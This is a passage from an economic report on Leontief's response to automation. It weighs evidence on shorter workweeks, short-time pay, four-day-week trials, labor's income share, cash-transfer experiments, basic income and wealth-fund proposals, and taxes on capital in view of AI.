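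Higher pay also means that workers give up more income for each hour they take off. That effect seems to have come to offset the desire for leisure. NBER's *Shorter Hours Raise Living Standard of the Poor* summarizes research by the economist Dora Costa, who found that in the 1890s the lowest-paid tenth of workers worked nearly 11 hours a day and the highest-paid tenth almost 9. By 1991 the lowest-paid tenth worked roughly 7.5 hours and the highest-paid tenth roughly 8.5.

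Whether a law to shorten hours would benefit Americans depends on why they work 40 hours. It would make many of them worse off if they prefer money to free time, but if employers' fixed costs and other people's spending keep them at 40 hours, it could give them the shorter hours they want but can't get individually. Kellogg's experience offers some evidence for both explanations.

### Whether shorter hours create jobs

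Economists often object that work sharing assumes a fixed amount of work, a mistake they call the lump of labor fallacy. The amount of work depends on what labor costs and what people buy. If shorter hours raise the hourly cost of labor, employers may buy machines or produce less, leaving less work to share.

Sandwichman's *Why You Can't Have a Shorter Workweek* collects 21 such objections and argues that they contradict each other. Opponents warn that shorter hours will reduce output, and also that workers will produce just as much in less time, so nobody new will get a job. Both can be true, but of different firms. The more shorter hours raise output per hour, the fewer jobs they create. If a firm cuts the week from 39 hours to 35 for its 100 workers and they produce no more per hour, it needs about 111 people to do the same work. If output per hour rises by 5%, it needs about 106, and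 if it rises by 11.4%, it needs only the original 100.

Leontief was less vulnerable to the fallacy than many advocates of shorter hours, because he wanted hourly wages to stay the same. But most actual reforms cut hours without cutting weekly pay, which raised hourly wages.

In West Germany, the metalworkers' union won a cut in weekly hours from 40 to 38.5 in 1985 and reached 35 in 1995. Other industries cut hours at different speeds, which let the economist Jennifer Hunt compare them in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999). Actual hours fell almost as much as standard hours, and hourly wages rose enough to make up most or all of the lost pay. Hunt found no sign that the cuts created the hoped-for jobs and concluded that they may have reduced employment.

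France shortened its legal week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, mostly without loss of monthly pay. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours with similar people already on shorter schedules. The first group was more likely to be out of work a year later, and they estimated the employment loss at 2 to 4%. Minimum-wage workers were affected most, as one would expect if higher hourly labour costs caused the losses.

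The better-known French reform cut the week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for the rest. The government also reduced payroll taxes for firms that made the change. The labor ministry's researchers attributed about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002 to the whole package, roughly 2% of private employment. If new hires had made up all the lost hours, employment would have risen by 11%. The tax cuts may account for much of the actual increase, since cheaper labor creates jobs whatever the length of the week.

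Two later studies tried to isolate the effect of shorter hours. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá (2008) compared large firms with small ones that had more time to comply. They found no gain in total employment, but more people changed jobs or took second ones. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer (2009) compared Alsace and Moselle with the rest of France. That region has two extra public holidays, a legacy of German rule, which employers there could count toward the reduction. Hours therefore fell less there, but employment did no worse than elsewhere.

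These studies are fairly strong evidence against shortening the work week while raising hourly wages to keep total pay the same. They are weaker evidence against Leontief's proposal, because he rejected that method. The 35-hour reform is closer to his scheme because public money covered part of the cost, though the money went to employers rather than workers.

### Paying people to work less in a slump

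German short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*, is closer still, an example of the European practice Leontief praised in 1979. When an employer who is short of orders cuts hours, the unemployment insurance system pays workers 60% of the net earnings they lose, or 67% if they have children. The hourly wage stays the same, so someone whose hours fall by a fifth loses about 8% of their pay instead of 20%. Huberman and Minns trace the practice to an old habit of sharing work in recessions, which European governments built into their first unemployment insurance laws. American law mostly excluded people on short hours.

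About 1.5 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak in 2009, and nearly six million in the spring of 2020. In 2009 the economy shrank by more than 5% while unemployment barely rose. Firms would have kept many of their short-time workers without the subsidy, so it saved fewer jobs than the number of people who received it. Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn (2011), at the OECD, estimated that it saved over 200,000 German jobs in that recession. Almut Balleer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?*, found that the permanent rules, which firms can rely on when a recession starts, saved jobs at low cost. They detected no effect from the extra generosity that governments added during the crisis.

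This evidence on short-time pay is the best support for Leontief's combination of shorter hours and transfers, but it comes from temporary slumps. Once orders recover, workers return to full time and the payments end. If a machine has permanently removed a fifth of the work, the payments have no natural end, and they may keep workers at a shrinking firm when another employer could use them. The value of permanent short-time pay therefore depends on whether Leontief was right to expect that no other employer would need these workers.

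### Four-day-week trials

In most of the recent trials, workers receive full pay for 80% of their usual hours in return for a promise to maintain output. If output is maintained, the firm has no reason to hire. The trials can therefore show whether output holds up and whether workers fare better, but they provide almost no evidence on spreading work over more people.

The largest study of workers' health and satisfaction is *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (2025), by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries for six months, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual schedules. Employees in the four-day-week trials reported less burnout, better mental and physical health and more job satisfaction. Those whose hours fell most generally improved most.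 Better sleep and less fatigue explained part of the gain.

The evidence on output is thinner. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes an earlier trial with more than 900 workers at 33 businesses. None of the companies planned to return to a five-day week, and 97% of workers wanted to continue. Firms that supplied figures reported 8% more revenue over the trial, and 38% more than in the same period a year before. A day off could not plausibly explain a 38% rise, and without similar firms for comparison the 8% is hard to interpret too, because revenue can also rise with prices or a recovering economy. Microsoft Japan reported a 40% productivity gain from its own four-day trial, but it also capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, which it could have done on a five-day week.

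Employers volunteer for these trials, and a manager who expects a four-day week to fail is unlikely to sign up. Employees know what the study is about and have a reason to report that it is going well. Many of the firms do office work with time to spare. In a survey of 3,000 employees that Schawbel led in 2018, 45% thought they could finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions. Nurses and bus drivers can't usually save a day by skipping meetings, so hospitals and bus companies would need more staff and the money to pay them. That would create jobs, but it would be a different policy from the one in the trials, and more expensive.

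The results on well-being are convincing enough for firms like those that took part, but they do not justify assuming that a whole country could cut hours by a fifth at no cost.

### Proposals in 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill for a 32-hour week. The bill would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring...*). Employers could schedule longer weeks if they paid overtime, but they could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

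This breaks Leontief's rule against making up lost pay through hourly wages. For the worker in the earlier example, keeping $800 a week on a 32-hour schedule raises the cost of an hour by 25%, from $20 to $25. The overtime rule could also work against the bill's purpose. If the employer kept the 40-hour schedule and the $20 base rate, paying time and a half for eight hours would bring the weekly bill to $880. That is $22 an hour, which is cheaper than the $25 for the shorter week, so a firm with plenty of work might pay the overtime.

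Supporters reply that workers have already earned the raise. Sataua cites figures showing that net productivity has risen by about 90% since 1979, and typical hourly pay by about 33%. Had pay kept up, it would be some 43% higher, so a 25% raise would close only part of the gap. This reasonably answers the charge that the country can't afford the bill, but it doesn't meet Leontief's objection, because a firm choosing between a worker and a machine compares their current costs, regardless of what it should have paid since 1979. The timetable is also fast. The bill would change the rules for all covered workers in four years, while Schor estimates that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, move to 32 hours within a decade.

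In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) doubts that AI has had much effect on employment so far. He argues that even a huge jump in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because hours can fall instead. Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, the French about 1,500 and Germans 1,330. In Baker's example, productivity rises by a third and the hours worked by 150 million people fall from 270 billion a year to 180 billion, or 1,200 each. The arithmetic is wrong, because that reduction requires productivity to rise by half. A rise of a third would reduce the total to about 202 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker, still close to the German level.

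Baker's general point still holds after the correction. But in his example the entire productivity gain goes to leisure, so output doesn't grow, whereas Leontief wanted family incomes to keep rising. Baker also doesn't say how workers would keep their annual pay. They would keep it if hourly wages rose with productivity, but Leontief feared that wages would not do so in an automated economy.

Skeptics doubt that firms will share the gain with workers. Schawbel supports shorter weeks but points out that the personal computer extended work into evenings and weekends, and expects companies to fill any time AI saves with new tasks. The Australian economist Jericho (2026), in *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*, thinks investment in AI is now so large that it can pay off only by replacing labor. Since 1991, Australian productivity has risen by 56% and real hourly earnings by 42%, after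 two decades in which they rose almost equally. New tasks would keep people employed, whereas replacement would not, but neither outcome would shorten the workweek.

Spencer concludes that neither technology nor employers who volunteer will shorten hours much without pressure from governments, unions and workers. That is too strong for the United States before 1929, when rising wages caused much of the fall in hours. It better fits postwar Europe, where governments legislated longer vacations.

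## Income apart from wages: statistics, cash experiments and the basic income debate

In Leontief's two illustrations from 1982, people in Paradise starve because they have no wages, while the Iowa farm family lives well because it owns its machines. Most workers are not in the family's position. Taylor estimates on Conversable Economist that about 90% of the farm's neighbors left farming in the fifty years before 1982, and they had no tractor to provide them with an income. Workers who own no machines would need the transfers, and how much they need would depend on how much of the country's income is still paid as wages.

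### Labor's share so far

Leontief expected labor's share of income to fall as machines took over mental work, and it has fallen slowly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put the American share at 60% today and report that it fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980.

Other measures of labor's share of income range from about 50% to over 70%, because economists disagree about what to count. Suppose an economy has $100 of income, divided roughly as it is in the United States. Employees receive $50 in pay and benefits, people who run their own businesses receive $6, and $7 goes to sales, property and similar taxes. Another $17 covers wear on buildings and equipment, and the remaining $20 is profit, interest and rent.

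Employees' pay is 50% of the total, or 54% if the taxes are left out. Business owners' income is partly pay for their own work, and counting two-thirds of it as labor income raises the share to 58%. Some economists also subtract the $17, since nobody can spend money that has to replace worn-out equipment, and that raises labor's share to 71%.

These choices also affect the trend. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin traced about a third of the fall in the main official measure to how statisticians estimate the pay of the self-employed.

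Labor's share also does not measure inequality among workers, because a chief executive's salary counts as labor income. If labor's share had fallen from 64% to 60% since 1979 while productivity rose by 90%, average pay could have risen by 78%, compared with the 33% rise in typical pay that supporters of the 32-hour bill cite. Most of the gap between productivity and typical pay must therefore come from unequal pay and differences in how the figures adjust for prices. Taxing only the owners of capital to pay for the transfers would leave the gains of highly paid workers untaxed.

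### How far it could fall by 2030

The Anthropic Institute, a research group at the AI company Anthropic, published Korinek and colleagues' model in September 2026. In the model, AI can take over tasks in "cognitive" jobs, such as management, sales and office work, but not in other jobs, such as construction. Displaced cognitive workers have to look for jobs of the second kind, which takes time. Firms also need more capital, so owners of capital earn a higher return. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

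| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
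| Other wages, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

There would be little need for Leontief's proposal in the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, labor's share falls nearly as much in four years as it did in the previous forty, yet unemployment stays below 5% and the average wage rises slightly. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI, and the median answers produced results close to this scenario.

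In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of all tasks and creates no new ones for people. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly the same amount either way, and owners of capital receive the whole gain.

This resembles Leontief's forecast for income as a whole but not for individual workers, because wages outside the cognitive jobs rise by a third. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on leaving out advances in robotics. They also note that in standard models the gains eventually go to workers, because investors keep building machines until the return on capital is back to normal, but Leontief did not expect such a recovery.

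Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. The transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

### What people do with cash

OpenResearch, a nonprofit launched by OpenAI head Sam Altman, ran what was then the largest American study of cash payments, according to Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024). *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examined the study's effects on work. Two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21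 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by about 40%.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. The share of recipients in the labor market was 4.1 percentage points lower. For every dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not find better jobs. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference disappeared in the second and third. OpenResearch noted that cash alone cannot fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

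Economists usually count the lost work against the program. Leontief might have seen it differently, since people were choosing to work a little less without becoming poorer, as workers had done before the 1940s. But shorter hours share work only if someone else wants the hours given up, and employers in these years had plenty of vacancies.

Smaller payments have had little effect on work. Baby's First Years gave low-income mothers in four American cities either $333 or $20 a month for six years, and Vivalt and colleagues report that its evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment. In a study of 2,880 residents of Chelsea, Massachusetts, 1,746 received $200 to $400 a month for nine months, and the payments had no significant effect on employment or hours.

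In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. This mostly replaced benefits they already received, so the experiment tested the removal of conditions more than the effect of extra money. Recipients worked about six more days in a year than the comparison group, but Finland tightened its ordinary unemployment rules halfway through the experiment, which makes this result harder to interpret. Recipients also rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, though most people in both groups did not answer the well-being survey.

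None of these studies shows what would happen if a government paid everyone permanently. A lifetime payment might reduce work more than a three-year one, which gives few people a reason to abandon a career or retire at 50. Or it might reduce work less in any one year, because people with temporary money have a reason to take time off while it lasts. If people across the whole country worked less, employers would have to raise wages, produce less or buy machines, whereas they hardly notice when a thousand people do. Rents and other prices might change too. Many recipients of a national program would also have to pay higher taxes to fund it, which participants in the studies did not.

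Alaska comes closest to filling the gap. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) from its oil fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not change total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that recipients' extra spending created enough jobs to make up for those who worked less. This finding is encouraging for Leontief, but the dividend is much too small to live on.

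### Leontief's transfers and a universal basic income

Both policies give people income that does not come from an employer, but they work differently.

| | Leontief's transfers | Universal basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives them | People with no wages or too little, especially working families | Everyone |
| Conditions | Low earnings or reduced hours, with the detailed rules left open | None |
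| Link to work | They supplement wages as hours fall | The payment is the same whether or not a person works |
| Funding | Other income shares, mostly capital | Varies by proposal |
| Purpose | To keep family incomes rising while people share less work | To guarantee everyone a minimum income |

The difference matters most when someone is offered more work. In the earlier example, a worker earns $640 for 32 hours and receives a $160 transfer. If she returns to 40 hours, she earns $800 and loses the transfer, so she gains nothing from the extra day. A basic income would let her keep both the payment and the extra day's wages, less tax. Leontief's design therefore gives workers a stronger reason to stay on short hours, which is useful when jobs are scarce but would waste labor if employers were short of workers.

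Leontief does not endorse a universal basic income in any of the texts described here. He wanted to expand existing programs, which points toward a larger welfare state. Later advocates of basic income share his concern about machines and wages, but that does not show they took the idea from him.

### From the Triple Revolution to the proposals of 2026

A more radical proposal had come fifteen years before his testimony, in March 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Theobald sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines could soon produce almost unlimited goods with little labor, but that the link between income and jobs was holding this system back because people without work could not buy what it produced. They wanted the government to guarantee every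 individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right".

The timing was unfortunate, since unemployment had fallen to 3.8% two years later. Leontief agreed with the group's diagnosis but proposed to weaken the link between income and jobs rather than end it. Most adults would still have a job, but with shorter hours, and transfers would make up for the lost pay.

Some of the people building AI now favor proposals closer to the memorandum's. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and now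 prefers forms of ownership, either public wealth funds or a share of computing power for everyone.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares such plans by how much control they give citizens over capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do essentially all human work. Under a basic income, citizens control companies only through the governments they elect. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and pays out the dividends, also gives the public a shareholder's votes. Universal basic capital puts the shares in each person's name. Berggruen and Gardels favor this version in *Universal Basic Capital*. It would put everyone in roughly the position of the Iowa farmer.

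The case for ownership rests partly on the fear that governments might stop supporting citizens whose labor they no longer need, since strikes would have lost their power. Leontief did not share this fear because he assumed that the vote would protect people. Trammell and Ho describe the fear and consider giving each citizen a switch to shut down some machinery. But they point out that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who do not work, so the fear may be exaggerated.

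Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50% in the major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that these companies differ greatly from the industries behind existing wealth funds such as Norway's and Alaska's. The payments would also be small. At a 4% return, the fund would earn $280 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. Paying them $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $80 trillion. One advantage of a fund is that its income should grow if AI makes capital more valuable.

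Other proposals would insure workers against displacement. *Resilient by Design*, a plan on Ioana Marinescu's website, would first give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which typically makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less. An income guarantee would follow if joblessness became widespread and lasting. Litan also proposes insurance for the transition in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

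Insurance that covers only one cause of job loss can be hard to deliver. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance more than sixty years ago for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of them. Proving that someone lost a job because of AI, rather than weak sales or bad management, would often be even harder. Short-time benefits of the kind Leontief praised do not require such proof, because they depend only on the hours lost.

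Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that providing income apart from wages doesn't require a new kind of program. Most Americans, including children and retirees, have no job at any given time, and existing welfare programs already support many of them. Better machines make these programs easier to afford. Of the current proposals, this is probably the closest to Leontief's view that the United States already had an income policy and needed to expand it.

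*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay published by an institute at the AI company Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies on four tests: how much power they give citizens, how well they protect people's welfare, how feasible they are, and how well they would work in different futures. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title uses an automated system to assess 24 policies and favors a gradual strategy built around a negative income tax. Such rankings depend on the criteria and forecasts used. By the essay's tests, Leontief's transfers should work well in different futures, since spending rises only when hours or earnings fall, but they give workers no power over the machines.

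### Cost, work incentives and taxes on capital

A negative income tax pays people with low earnings, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 30 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $20,000 gets $6,000, and the payment ends at $40,000. A basic income of $12,000 with a 30% income tax would leave each person with the same amount as the negative income tax does. The person earning $20,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $6,000 in tax.

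This answers part of the objection that a basic income costs too much. Paying every American adult $12,000 would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP, but many people would return some or all of it in taxes. The real cost is the money transferred from some people to others, and the effect of the taxes that fund the transfer. In this example, the 30% pays only for the basic income, so people would also owe the taxes that fund everything else.

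In response to the work-incentive objection, *Resilient by Design* argues that the effects on work are generally limited and matter less if jobs become permanently scarce. The OpenResearch results fit the first claim only loosely, because 28 cents of lost income per dollar would be expensive in a national program. The second claim is stronger, but it depends on a permanent scarcity of jobs that has not happened. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects basic income as the goal for a different reason. It would put the economic dignity of workers and families first.

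Taxes on capital are the obvious way to pay for transfers if most of the gains go to capital. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the transfer of 9% of GDP equals about 16% of all capital income, or 37% of the increase in capital income from AI. Those rates would come on top of existing taxes, and they would be higher as a share of actual profit, because capital income in the model includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment.

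Taxing capital can also reduce investment, which Leontief wanted to protect. In influential models by Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986), the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. Investors respond to the tax by investing less until their after-tax return recovers, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning (2020) showed that the result often fails even under the models' own assumptions. The result should also matter less in an automated economy, where people depend less on wages, though lower investment would still leave less income to tax.

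In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that the government in their model should tax robots while workers too old to change occupations are still employed, and stop once those workers have retired. Slowing automation in this way would break Leontief's rule against obstructing technology, though only for a generation.

His rule does not exclude every tax on machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5 to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. A firm could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that cost more before tax. Leontief wanted prices to reflect costs accurately, so he could have supported bringing the two rates closer together. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan,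 Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers changes to how capital is taxed and who owns it, in scenarios where capital's share of income rises.
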